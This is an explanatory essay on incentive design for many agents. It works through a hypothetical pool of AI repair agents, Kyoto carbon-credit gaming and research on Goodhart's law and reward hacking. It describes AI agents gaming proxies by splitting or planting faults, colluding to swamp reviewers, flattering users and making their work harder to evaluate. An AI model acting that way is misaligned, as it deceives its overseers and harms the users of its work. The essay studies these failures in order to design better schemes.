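# Designing Incentives for Many Agents That Withstand Gaming and Second-Order Effects

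## Proxies, incentives and the orders of effects

An incentive scheme is a set of rules that ties rewards and penalties to some measurement of behaviour. Examples include sales commissions, pollution fines and the scores developers use to train AI models. The designer is whoever sets the rules to achieve a particular outcome. The agents are the people, firms or AI systems whose behaviour the designer wants to influence.

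The designer's goal is the outcome it wants. Often nobody can measure that outcome, or not soon enough to base payments on it, so the designer pays on a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for the goal. An agent games the scheme when it raises the proxy in a way that does not serve the goal. Side effects are changes in something the designer cares about that the payment does not count. They can occur even when agents work honestly, because effort tends to move towards whatever the scheme measures.

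Suppose a company runs 20 AI agents, which we will call the repair pool, to fix faults in its software. An agent earns 10 points for each fix that passes review by other AI agents. The company's goal is software that works for its users, and its proxy for that goal is the number of accepted fixes. An agent that splits one repair into three submissions, or plants a fault in order to fix it, is gaming the proxy. An agent whose sound repairs make the program slower causes a side effect. The company also counts the faults that users report in the 90 days after each fix, but never awards points based on that count. The count is a held-out measure, which is a measure of the goal that the designer records but does not reward, so that no agent gains by distorting it.

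### Best responses and equilibrium

What an agent gains from an action usually depends on what the other agents do. Its best response is the action from which it gains the most, given their actions. In an equilibrium, every agent is playing a best response, so none can gain by changing only its own behaviour.

Suppose each agent in the repair pool can write two thorough fixes a day or five quick patches. Thorough fixes always work; one quick patch in five does. The reviewers can check 60 submissions a day with care, and then they accept only what works. Above 60 they skim, and four quick patches in five get through along with all the thorough fixes. One agent's daily earnings are then:

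| This agent writes | The other 19 write thorough fixes | The other 19 write quick patches |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough fixes | 20 points | 20 points |
| Quick patches | 10 points | 40 points |

Each agent earns the most points by working the way the others do, whether thoroughly or quickly, so the same rules have two equilibria. In the thorough one, the company awards 400 points a day for 40 working repairs. In the quick one, it awards 800 points for 20. Having several equilibria is common and need not involve any bad behaviour. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of what can go wrong among interacting AI systems, gives the example of driving on the left or the right, either of which is safe as long as everyone does the same.

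A designer can also measure a scheme's exploitability, which is the most a single agent could gain by departing from the behaviour the designer expects. When all 20 agents are thorough, exploitability is zero, because a lone agent that switches to quick patches loses 10 points a day. But zero exploitability doesn't rule out gains when several agents switch together. If seven do, submissions rise from 40 to 61, the reviewers start to skim, and each of the seven doubles its earnings. If the agents arrange this, it is collusion, meaning that they coordinate for their own gain against the purpose of the scheme. Seven agents could also end up switching without any arrangement.

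### How proxies fail

Social scientists described the problem with proxies in the 1970s. Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. Campbell's law, after the psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more weight an indicator carries in social decisions, the more people tamper with it and the more it distorts the process it should monitor. The Lucas critique, after the economist Robert Lucas, offers a reason for such failures. People choose their behaviour in response to the policy they live under, so a relationship that held under one policy may fail under the next. The software company's records might show that agents with many accepted fixes also left few faults behind. If those records date from before the company paid by the fix, they are a poor guide to what will happen afterwards.

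Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, made the idea more exact. They treat the goal and the proxy as two functions, G and M, of the state of the world, and have the designer accept only those states in which M exceeds a threshold. A Goodhart effect occurs when this pressure makes the statistical relationship between M and G collapse. They separate four ways for that to happen:

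- Regressional: the highest proxy values owe something to error, so choosing them selects for error too.
- Extremal: pressure pushes the proxy into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds.
- Causal: the designer's own intervention changes whatever connected the proxy with the goal.
- Adversarial: an agent with different aims breaks the connection.

Regressional failure affects every inexact measure, but it is also the mildest kind. Suppose the proxy M equals the goal G plus an error, where G and the error are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and the same variance. A fix that scores 10 on the proxy then has an expected value of 5 on the goal, so the designer still does better on average by picking high scores than low ones. Under adversarial failure, high scores may not mean better results, because an agent can push M up while G falls. The standard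 example is the bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which is said to have led people to breed cobras, though Manheim and Garrabrant call this history "supposed".

Their scheme mostly covers cases with one designer and one agent. In *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, Manheim (2018) went on to identify five failures that require several agents.

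| Failure mode | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental steering | Agents jointly push a system into a state that at least one of them did not foresee | Two pricing programs on Amazon drove a biology book to tens of millions of dollars |
| Coordination failure | Agents with compatible goals get in each other's way | Researchers spend on winning grants what the research itself needed |
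| Adversarial optimisation | One agent exploits the gaps in another's model of the world | Traders make trades that lure others into buying or selling |
| Input spoofing and filtering | One agent feeds another false evidence, or hides true evidence | Sellers post false reviews in a rating system |
| Goal co-option | One agent alters the system on which another runs or relies | An attacker changes the stored labels from which a model learns |

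The seven agents that swamp the reviewers without coordinating are a case of accidental steering. Each agent's extra patches would be harmless alone. Manheim thinks such failures are unavoidable in sufficiently complex systems because every agent must work with a simplified model of the others. He also thinks designers can reduce many of them by anticipating them.

### Counting effects by order

To anticipate these effects, it helps to ask who is responding to whom. A first-order effect is an agent's own response to the scheme while everyone else's behaviour stays fixed. A second-order effect is how other agents, including newcomers, respond to that changed behaviour. A third-order effect is how the designer revises the rules in response, and how agents behave because they expect the revision. In the repair pool, one agent taking up quick patches would be a first-order effect. Imitators and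 overstretched reviewers would be second-order effects. A new daily limit on submissions, and a rush of patches in the week before it starts, would be third-order effects. This count is a working convention, as the literature has no agreed one, and people often use "second-order" loosely for any unintended consequence.

A well-documented case similar to the cobra story shows all three. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, Joint Implementation let countries with emission targets earn credits for projects that cut greenhouse gases, and sell them abroad. Each credit stood for one tonne of carbon dioxide or its equivalent. Some chemical plants in Russia earned credits by burning two waste gases. HFC-23 is a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. SF6, sulphur hexafluoride, is used in electrical equipment, but some of it leaves the plant as waste. *Has Joint Implementation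 reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015) gives the treaty's conversion rates, which counted a tonne of HFC-23 as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide and a tonne of SF6 as 23,900. With credits above €10 in mid-2011, burning one tonne of HFC-23 brought in more than €117,000. The goal was lower emissions, the proxy was the amount of waste gas destroyed, and the credit revenue from HFC-23 could exceed the cost of making the refrigerant itself.

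Three projects covered four plants at two sites. Two of the projects began under rules with safeguards that removed the reward for extra waste. In June 2011 the operators switched to revised plans without the safeguards and applied them retroactively from January 2010. The original documents stated that the plants were already burning some of their HFC-23 before the projects began, but the revised ones denied this. A different auditor confirmed each version.

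The first-order effect was an immediate jump in waste generation, which reached unprecedented levels at the plants in the second quarter of 2011, mostly because they made more waste per tonne of product rather than more product. The third project, for SF6 at the HaloPolymer plant in Perm, never had safeguards. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reports that waste SF6 there ran at 16.9% of useful output between 2008 and 2010, against 2% before the plant could earn credits. According to the plant's project document (UNFCCC, 2011), the sale of credits was the project's only income and only stimulus. Kollmuss and colleagues estimate the excess at all four plants at 28 to 33 million credits, or 66 to 79% of those issued for the periods without safeguards.

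Some of the reported rise may not have happened. The monitoring reports for two of the projects sometimes show more HFC-23 burned than generated. The two SF6 projects claimed to prevent 93 to 199 tonnes of emissions a year, but before the projects began, Russia's national inventory had put the whole country's SF6 emissions at 28 to 53 tonnes a year. Making needless gas and burning it is gaming, as is merely reporting having done so, and it makes no difference to the buyer of a credit which one the plant did.

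Almost all of the climate damage came through the second-order effect. *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* (Yeo, 2015) explains that the plants burned the extra gas, so the gas itself did not do the harm. The harm arose because buyers abroad used the credits in place of cutting their own emissions, on the understanding that someone in Russia had made the cut for them. The treaty required a country to cancel one of its own emission allowances for each credit it issued, so that a false credit would oblige it to make a real cut elsewhere. But Russia, whose industry had shrunk after the end of the Soviet Union, held far more allowances than it needed and could cancel the surplus without reducing its emissions. Kollmuss and colleagues estimate that the whole mechanism may have led to about 600 million tonnes of extra emissions, though most of its doubtful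 credits had nothing to do with waste gas.

Auditors may have responded too. Project owners chose and paid their own auditors, and one firm came to work on projects that produced 78% of the mechanism's credits. In a random sample of 60 projects, the claim that the project depended on credit income was implausible for 77% of those the firm had approved, compared with 12% of those other auditors had approved. This is consistent with owners seeking lenient auditors, although the firm's market share also grew in later years, when projects may have been worse regardless of who audited them.

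Regulators were slow to tighten oversight. Host governments could approve projects and issue credits under their own rules, without international oversight, and 97% of credits were issued that way. Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts* reports that countries were advised as early as 2011 to adopt a single, internationally supervised track. In 2015, the vice-chair of the mechanism's supervisory committee was still asking for collective supervision, according to Climate Home News' *Russia, Ukraine dodgy carbon offsets cost the climate*. The case also doesn't fit well with a model in which one designer revises the rules, because the treaty's members wanted lower emissions, while the Russian authorities who oversaw the projects had little reason to mind false credits. The one rule change that mattered made the problem worse.

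### The same gas under different rules

The Clean Development Mechanism, Kyoto's parallel scheme for developing countries, also paid for burning HFC-23, and the evidence on it is more divided. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) found that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could claim no credits, and that the mechanism's rules seemed to be the main influence on how much refrigerant they made. The European Union and New Zealand banned the credits from their carbon markets.

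*The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016) weighs credits issued without emission cuts against cuts that earned no credits to estimate the net effect on emissions. It covers 12 projects, 11 in China and one in Mexico, between 2006 and 2013. The rules capped each plant's credits at its highest refrigerant output in 2001–04 multiplied by its lowest waste rate in those years or 3%, whichever was lower. Officials had announced the programme in 2003, so managers had a year or more to raise their plants' caps by increasing output or waste before the rules applied to them. Earlier research suggests that they did.

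The ceiling also caused under-crediting. If a plant had a ceiling of 300 tonnes and grew until it would have released 450, it burned the last 150 without payment, because the profit on the first 300 covered the cost. In the middle scenario of Munnings and colleagues, over-crediting came to 5,926 tonnes of HFC-23 and under-crediting to 5,941, so the two almost cancelled out.

That balance rests on one expert's guess that, without the scheme, emissions would have grown by 4.6% a year until 2008 and not at all after that. Across all the study's scenarios, the net result ranges from 147 million tonnes of extra carbon dioxide equivalent to 555 million tonnes saved. The worst figures assume that plants would soon have installed burners without being paid to. The study knew of no plant in a developing country that had done so, so those figures are probably too pessimistic. Gaming still did harm.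 Without perverse incentives, the projects in the same middle scenario would have saved a net 5,129 tonnes of HFC-23, equal to about 76 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Gaming used up nearly all of that margin, which the conservative ceiling had created.

The authors do not extend the result to Russia, where the rules differed, or to projects with higher costs. Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* (2016) puts the cost of burning the gas at under €1 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, against credit prices that peaked above €24. Few schemes have such a wide margin for underpaying an agent while keeping it working.

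Removing the payment also has effects. Munnings and colleagues cite an estimate that the plants would release about 112 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year if they left the mechanism. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, reports that global HFC-23 emissions reached a record in 2019. Since 2020, an amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on the ozone layer, has required countries to capture and destroy the gas.

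### Incentives for AI agents

Owners of chemical plants respond to credits because they want money. For an AI agent, "incentive" can mean three things, which act at different speeds. The first is the training reward. A developer scores the model's behaviour, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The second is selection, in which developers and users keep and copy some agents and drop others. The third is a payoff described in the prompt, such as 10 points for each accepted fix. This can change behaviour within a single run, but only to the extent that earlier training has disposed the model to act on it.

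Selection is the easiest to overlook because it works even if no agent wants anything. Suppose seven of the 20 repair agents happen to write quick patches, enough to make the reviewers skim. Each week the company retires the five lowest earners and replaces them with copies of the highest. The number of quick patchers goes from 7 to 12, then 17, then 20, so after three weeks the whole pool is gaming the proxy even though no agent has changed its behaviour.

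The effect of such pressure depends on the model. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which language-model agents played a cooperation game and passed successful strategies on to the next generation. Populations of Claude cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time throughout. GPT-4 began near 70% and declined, and Gemini was often below 60%. Developers have long since replaced those versions, so the ranking is no longer useful, but the finding that the same rules produced different levels of cooperation still is.

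Hammond and colleagues give several reasons to study populations of agents separately from single agents. Software is easy to copy, so the populations can be very large, and they act faster than people can follow. Developers have mostly tested their systems one at a time. Even agents that are each aligned with their own user can produce bad results together. In one of the survey's experiments, two copies of GPT-3.5 were trained on different national conventions for making way for an ambulance. Together they failed to clear the road in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without that training. The researchers expect failures like this, where all the agents want the same thing, to disappear as models improve, but they do not expect the same of conflict or collusion, which more capable models may make worse.

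Shared origins are the reason most relevant to incentive schemes. Many agents run on a few underlying models, so their mistakes and discoveries tend to coincide. Suppose each of the 20 agents in the repair pool has a 5% chance of discovering quick patches in a given week. If the agents are independent, the chance that seven or more do so in the same week, enough to overwhelm the reviewers, is about 1 in 30,000. If they are copies of one model that all behave alike, the chance is 1 in 20.

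## Stating the goal and choosing what to reward

Designers who begin with the data they already have tend to reward whatever is easy to count. It is safer to write down everything the goal includes first, and only then ask what anyone can measure. For the repair pool, "software that works for its users" includes at least five things:

| Part of the goal | What the company could record | Delay | Rewarded now? |
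|---|---|---|---|
| Faults get fixed | Fixes that pass review | Hours | Yes |
| Fixes last | Fixes that need no further repair within 30 days | A month | No |
| The program stays fast | Running time on a standard set of tasks | Hours | No |
| The code stays easy to change | Engineers' ratings of a sample | Weeks | No |
| No new security holes appear | Little, until someone finds one | Possibly years | No |

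Each row is a dimension of the goal. Agents tend to neglect an unrewarded dimension if it competes for working time with a rewarded one and they have no reason of their own to attend to it. Durability is most at risk of neglect here, because the quickest way to close more faults is to take less care over each.

Writing the list can also reveal disagreements. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, treats unclear or conflicting goals as a cause of failure in their own right. If committee members want different things from a school, such as curious pupils, employable pupils or informed citizens, there may be no measure that tracks all of them. Manheim recommends that they debate their differences and compromise before anyone chooses a measure.

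### How effort moves between tasks

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) provides the standard economic model of this problem. In the model, an agent divides its effort among several tasks. The designer cannot see the effort, only noisy measures of some of the results, and pays a fixed sum plus a rate for each unit measured. One of the paper's examples is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, which measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking.

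Let B₁ and B₂ be what the designer gains from a little more effort on the tested and the untested task. Let C₂₂ be how much each extra unit of untested work raises the cost to the teacher of the next one, and C₁₂ how much each extra unit of tested work raises that same cost. If the test is exact and the designer wants some of both kinds of work, the best rate of pay for the tested task is

α₁ = B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂

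When the tasks don't interact, C₁₂ is zero and the best rate is B₁. The best rate falls when the tasks compete for the same hours. If B₁ and B₂ are both 1, it is 0.5 when C₁₂ is half of C₂₂. It is zero when C₁₂ equals C₂₂, which means that an hour is equally burdensome to the teacher whichever task it goes to. If teaching one skill makes it easier to teach the other, C₁₂ is negative and the rate should exceed B₁. Noise in the test also lowers the best rate if the teacher dislikes risk.

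A flat payment can therefore be the best scheme even when a good measure of one task exists. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a homeowner who hires a builder. The work is worthless to the homeowner without care and attention to detail, which nobody can measure, but anyone can check whether the job finished on time. Any bonus for punctuality makes an hour spent on it worth more to the builder than an hour spent on care, so the builder puts all the effort into punctuality. The result holds even if the builder is indifferent to risk. It does require that the builder will do some work without a bonus and divide that work as the homeowner asks. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume both, reasoning that people enjoy working up to a point.

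The fast-food industry fits their account. Franchisees, who own the future value of their outlets, kept at least 90% of sales, while managers of company-owned outlets typically had no explicit incentives. Unlike an owner, a manager paid on sales has no reason to avoid running down the outlet to raise this month's sales. Firms may have had other reasons for the difference, so this is weak support.

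In the same model, the designer does better by splitting jobs, giving the easily measured tasks to one agent with strong rewards and the rest to another with weak ones. The software company could split off documentation or speed testing this way, but not durability, because closing a fault and closing it for good are the same piece of work.

*Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) shows that paying on something other than the goal generally falls short of the best result, even when the agent is neutral about risk. The shortfall depends on how the measure relates to the goal. Suppose an agent chooses two kinds of effort, the goal is worth their sum, and the cost is half the sum of their squares. The best choice is one unit of each, for a net gain of 1. If the designer pays only for the first kind, the net gain cannot exceed 0.5 at any rate of pay. If the measure also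 counts the second kind at half weight, the gain can reach 0.9. Raising the rate makes the agent work harder, but the designer has to change the measure to change how the agent divides its effort between the two kinds.

### Predicting the split

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt the multitask model to AI agents. Each dimension of the goal has an importance to the designer, w, and, if the scheme rewards it, a reward weight, r. A number λ between 0 and 1 describes how far the agent follows the reward rather than the goal itself. A developer can estimate it by comparing the agent's behaviour with and without evaluation. The agent then behaves as if each dimension had this effective weight:

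- λr + (1 − λ)w for a rewarded dimension
- (1 − λ)w for an unrewarded one

The distortion index is the effective weight divided by w.

The repair pool has two dimensions that matter equally, closing faults and making fixes last, so w is 1 for both. An agent has 100 units of effort to divide, output on each dimension is the square root of the effort spent on it, and λ is 0.8. If the company rewards only closures, with weight 1, the effective weights are 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 for closures and 0.2 for durability. With square-root output, the agent divides its effort in proportion to the squares of these weights, 1 to 0.04, so it spends about 96 units on closures and 4 on durability. The total value is then √96 + √4, or about 11.8, compared with 14.1 for an even split.

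| Reward weights (closures, durability) | Distortion indices | Effort | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1.0 and 0.2 | 96 and 4 | 11.8 |
| 0.5 and 0 | 0.6 and 0.2 | 90 and 10 | 12.6 |
| 1 and 0.5 | 1.0 and 0.6 | 74 and 26 | 13.7 |
| 1 and 1 | 1.0 and 1.0 | 50 and 50 | 14.1 |
| None | 0.2 and 0.2 | 50 and 50 | 14.1 |

Rewarding durability at only half its proper weight recovers about four-fifths of the loss. The agent's attachment to the goal matters as much. If λ were 0.2 instead of 0.8, rewarding closures alone would split effort 61 to 39 and lose less than 1% of the value.

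The index is most useful when the scheme is a reward model, a program that scores an AI system's outputs during training. The developer can find r by differentiating the score, or by altering outputs and measuring how the score changes, and can then rank the dimensions before deployment. Wang and Huang explain flattery this way. Human raters struggle to tell an unwelcome truth from a pleasing error, so the reward model gives user satisfaction more weight than the designer would, and the trained system over-invests in it.

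However, the indices are informative only when compared with each other. Wang and Huang state that an index below 1 on a rewarded dimension implies too little effort there, but the second row of the table is a counterexample. Closures have an index of 0.6, and the agent still spends 90 units on them when 50 would be best. In this example, the dimension with the highest index gets too much effort and the one with the lowest gets too little, regardless of the indices' absolute values.

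### Is distortion inevitable?

Wang and Huang conclude that distortion is inevitable because every real evaluation covers fewer dimensions than the goal has. The proof is sound under their assumptions, but it doesn't show how large the loss is. In the first row of the table, the loss is 17%, and a partial measure of durability cuts it to 3%. The proof also applies only if the scheme rewards something. With no reward, the agent follows the goal, because in the model it has 100 units of effort regardless of the reward. As Wang and Huang acknowledge, the loss also shrinks when work on a rewarded dimension improves an unrewarded one.

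They also argue that distortion gets worse as developers give an agent more tools. Each tool adds a dimension (whether the agent uses it correctly), and so does each interacting pair of tools (whether the output of one suits the other). If every pair interacts, 10 tools make 55 dimensions and 100 tools make 5,050. An evaluation team that can cover five dimensions per tool would cover 50 of the 55, but only 500 of the 5,050. The share covered tends to zero whenever the evaluation budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools.

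Wang and Huang think budgets nearly always grow more slowly, since the cost of adding a tool stays about the same while the cost of checking it against all the existing ones rises. That is plausible, but the result also assumes that the cost of checking a dimension never falls below some fixed amount, and that a constant share of tool pairs interact, however many tools there are. Cheap automated reviewers might make the first assumption false for a while. The second need not hold if a designer restricts which tools an agent may combine, which can keep the number of dimensions roughly in proportion to the number of tools. Counting dimensions also treats them as equally important, when a tenth of them might account for most of the value.

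#### Can one measure cover everything?

The designer could instead score the final outcome with a single number. In Wang and Huang's model, the goal is the weighted sum of all the dimensions, so a score that tracked that sum would give every dimension its proper weight, and the repair agent would split its effort evenly. Wang and Huang reject single scores, arguing that one number gives the agent one dimension of feedback and leaves the others uncontrolled, but this score would reward effort on all of them. The designer cannot tell from a single score which dimension went wrong, but the agent doesn't need that information to divide its effort well.

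The practical difficulty with rewarding broad outcomes is noise. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) characterises measures by their distortion and risk, and broad outcomes often have low distortion but high risk. The number of faults users report depends on durability, but also on how many users there are and what else changed that month. A person or firm paid on such a number bears the risk of events outside their control, and an AI system trained on it needs more trials to learn. If the company paid on its 90-day fault count, it could also no longer use that count as a held-out measure.

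#### Does less coverage mean more distortion?

The last step of the argument about tools is that distortion rises as coverage falls. Wang and Huang attribute this to their first proposition, which establishes only that some distortion exists at any incomplete coverage. The general claim is false. Take the repair pool's numbers (equal importance, square-root output, λ of 0.8) and let the goal have many dimensions, of which the scheme rewards some share:

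| Share of dimensions rewarded | Value lost, each rewarded with weight 1 | Value lost, same total reward spread over them |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0% | 0% |
| One half | 17% | 22% |
| One sixth | 25% | 51% |
| One hundredth | 7% | 88% |

With a fixed weight on each rewarded dimension, the loss peaks at one sixth and then declines, because the few rewarded dimensions soon run into diminishing returns and the agent divides the rest of its effort according to the goal. The loss keeps growing only in the last column, where the designer puts the whole reward on an ever smaller set of dimensions. A designer who cannot evaluate new dimensions as they appear should therefore avoid increasing the rewards on the old ones. To test their prediction directly, Wang and Huang propose giving the same model larger and larger sets of tools and recording its quality on unrewarded dimensions.

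### When a higher score means a worse result

All these losses are relative to the best possible result, and a scheme can fall well short of that and still be worth having. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask when optimising an incomplete proxy leaves the designer worse off than at the start. In their model, the designer values several attributes of the world, resources are limited, and the proxy counts only some of the attributes. If the agent maximises the proxy, every omitted attribute falls to its lowest possible level, because otherwise the agent could take a little more from an omitted attribute, spend it on one that counts, and score higher.

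Their example is a site that recommends content and has four goals: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. Each goal has a numerical level, and the site's resources limit the sum of the squared levels to 100. An even split puts each goal at 5, for a total of 20. If the proxy is revenue plus engagement, optimizing it raises those two to about 7.1 each and pushes the other two to their minimum. If that minimum is zero, the total drops to 14.1.

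Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the harm can be arbitrarily large if the floor is low enough and the designer's preferences satisfy a condition called compactness. Roughly, compactness means that gains in other attributes cannot keep making up for one attribute that falls without limit.

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, finds this condition both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the floor may not be low. If every attribute of the site began at 3, for a total of 12, optimising the proxy would raise the total to 14.1. It is too strong because it excludes any goal for which there is a limit to how bad things can get, although proxies plainly fail in such cases too. Neth offers two replacements:

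- Minimal Balance: every best feasible state keeps some omitted attribute above its floor. Optimising the proxy fully then misses the best result.
- Actual Balance: some omitted attribute is above its floor today, and any feasible state that puts it at the floor is worse than today's. Optimising the proxy fully then ends up worse than doing nothing.

A site that began at 4.5 on every attribute, for a total of 18, would satisfy Actual Balance, unlike the site that began at 3, because no feasible state with zero diversity is worth more than 17.3. Designers can ask whether any gain in what they reward could make up for something they left out falling to its minimum, and they can often answer without measuring anything. For the repair pool, if the fixes never lasted, no number of them would make the scheme acceptable.

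These results describe where optimisation ends but don't show how soon performance on the goal begins to fall. Neth suggests stopping when things get worse and then building a better proxy. This requires independent evidence of performance on the goal, which may arrive late or reflect unrelated events. The company's fault count, for example, is always 90 days behind.

#### Strong, weak and benign failure

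A proxy can also fail when the designer simply picks the highest scores, as the company does when it copies its top earners. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) treat the proxy as the goal plus an error and study how the goal's value changes among cases that score above a cutoff as the cutoff rises.

| Outcome | What happens as the cutoff rises |
|---|---|
| No failure | Proxy and goal stay correlated, and the goal approaches its maximum |
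| Benign | The correlation fades to zero, but the goal still approaches its maximum |
| Weak | The expected goal stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | The expected goal falls to its minimum |

Which of these occurs depends largely on whether extreme scores come from the goal or from the error. If both are normally distributed, extreme values of either are rare and the failure is benign, as in the earlier example of regressional failure. If the two are independent and the error produces extreme values far more often than the goal does, the failure is weak, because the top scores are mostly error and selecting them gains little.

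Strong failure can occur when large errors also tend to accompany poor results. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct such a case and show that the goal goes to zero as the cutoff rises. Something similar could happen in the repair pool. Suppose a few agents discover they can split one repair into hundreds of submissions, which gives them the top scores by a wide margin. Copying them merely wastes points if they also do a normal day's work, but if splitting takes up all their time, copying them fills the pool with agents that repair almost nothing.

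### Rewarding improvement rather than gaming

Computer scientists study a related problem called strategic classification, in which an algorithm sorts people into classes and people change their features to get a better result. Much of this work treats every such change as manipulation and looks for rules that resist it. But a rule that no effort can influence gives nobody a reason to improve. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) instead study when a rule can make it best for agents to invest the effort the designer wants.

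In their main example, a teacher grades a test and homework. A student can raise both scores by studying, or raise one by cheating on the test or copying the homework. Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to each score, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 3 points to one. Gaming raises either score alone faster, but matching an hour of study on both takes 80 minutes, 40 of cheating and 40 of copying. If the teacher weights the scores equally and returns do not diminish, an hour of study earns 4 points and an hour of gaming earns 3, so the student studies.

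If an hour of study added only 1 to each score, 20 minutes of cheating and 20 of copying would raise the scores just as much. No rule that rewards higher scores could then get the student to study, because the student could swap study for gaming and have time left over. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that whenever no such swap can match the scores with less effort, some weighted sum of the scores will induce the desired effort, and a fast algorithm finds the weights. For a single agent, more complicated rules have no advantage over a weighted sum.

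The best measures to combine are therefore those that honest work raises together but gaming raises only one at a time. For the repair pool, accepted fixes and fixes that need no further repair within 30 days make a good pair, because thorough work raises both. Quick patches raise only the first, and working on only the safest faults raises only the second.

Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the designer knows how effort turns into scores and that the agent responds perfectly. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) relaxes the second assumption for rules with a pass mark. Its agents may misunderstand what the rule rewards, and they work only hard enough to be reasonably sure of passing. Naggita (2026), in *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives*, studies how to classify people accurately when they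 can game the classifier as well as improve.

#### Agents with different abilities

One weighted sum may not suit everyone. Alon, Dobson and colleagues (2020), in *Multiagent Evaluation Mechanisms*, consider two types of student under one grading rule. Full-time study brings the first type 4 points on the test and p on homework, and brings the second type p on the test and 4 on homework. Full-time cheating brings the first type 9 on homework and nothing on the test, and brings the second type the reverse. What the teacher can do depends on p:

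- If p is 6, adding the two scores works, since study earns 10 and cheating 9.
- If p is 4, no weighted sum works. Putting more weight on the test keeps the first type honest but tempts the second to cheat on it. Grading on the lower of the two scores does work, because cheating never raises the lower one.
- If p is 1, no rule that rewards higher scores works.

In the last case, a student of the first type scores 4 on the test and 1 on the homework by studying, or 2 and 5 by splitting time between studying and cheating. Both of the latter scores are higher than the 1 and 4 that an honest student of the second type gets. So to keep the first type honest, the teacher must grade 4 and 1 above 1 and 4. By the same reasoning, keeping the second type honest requires grading 1 and 4 above 4 and 1.

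Alon and colleagues show that this pattern is general. Some rule keeps every agent honest unless there is a circle of agents in which each can match the next one's honest scores by gaming and at least one can exceed them. When no rule works for everyone, the designer may want the one that keeps the most agents honest. Finding it is NP-complete when the designer can choose any rule that rewards higher scores, so no known method is fast in every case.

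A pool of copies of one model is close to the single-agent case, where a weighted sum is enough. This is one advantage of shared origins, which also make agents' mistakes coincide. A pool of different models may need a lowest-score rule, or a separate rule for each model. Alon and colleagues require a single rule because students expect equal treatment, but a company running its own software may not have to treat its agents equally. They also assume that each agent's scores depend only on its own effort, whereas in the repair pool a patch's chance of acceptance depends on how many other patches arrive that day.

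### Choosing among measures

A designer who finds that a proxy omits something important can add a measure, weaken the reward or pay a flat amount. Other options are to keep the measures secret, rotate them or pay for joint results.

Adding a measure is usually the best choice when agents can't easily game the new one the same way as the old one. Manheim points out that testing pupils in more subjects achieves little if they cheat on tests. Extra measures also cost money and leave agents less sure what to concentrate on, and each one needs checking for loopholes. Wang and Huang conjecture that sufficiently capable agents will also spend effort on making their work harder to evaluate, in which case new measures may stop helping. The repair pool already has a crude version of this problem, since reviewers skim when there are too many patches.

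Weakening the reward makes sense when nobody can measure the omitted dimension. In the example, halving the weight on closures raised the value from 11.8 to 12.6, and cutting it to 0.1 would raise it to 13.9. The company could also cap the reward at two fixes a day per agent. If an agent wrote five quick patches while the reviewers were skimming, its reward would then fall from 40 points to 20, the same as for thorough work, so it would no longer gain from volume. It might still prefer quick patches if it could earn the 20 points in half a day and had another use for the rest.

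A flat payment removes the distortion but may also remove the effort. If the repair agent splits its effort evenly under flat pay, it produces more value than under the closures-only scheme as long as it supplies more than 69 of its 100 units. To beat the scheme that also rewards durability at half weight, it must supply more than 94. Flat pay is therefore a reasonable alternative to a single bad measure, but a poor substitute for a decent pair of measures. For AI agents, a flat payoff described in a prompt can work well if earlier training has given the model the right aims, but a flat score during training teaches the model nothing because it gives the algorithm no way to distinguish better behaviour from worse.

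Designers can spot some bad measures before launch. Manheim recommends "pre-gaming", in which the designer imagines how agents could exploit a proposed measure, then changes the measure or attaches conditions to the reward. But adding too many conditions can also do harm. If a school pays teachers for hours in class, then adds a requirement for each activity that this incentive neglects, teachers lose the freedom to choose what works best for their pupils.

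After launch, the clearest sign of a problem is that the proxy rises while other dimensions fall. If the repair agents started from an even split, rewarding closures alone would raise output on closures by 39% and cut output on durability by 72%. A manager who saw only the first figure would think the scheme was working. A sudden jump soon after payments begin is also suspicious, as with the waste gas at the Russian plants. A weaker correlation between the proxy and the held-out measure among top scorers is harder to interpret, because it occurs even when the failure is benign. The company should check whether the agents with the highest scores leave fewer faults than average ones. If they leave more, copying them will make the software worse.

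## Charging agents for their effects on others

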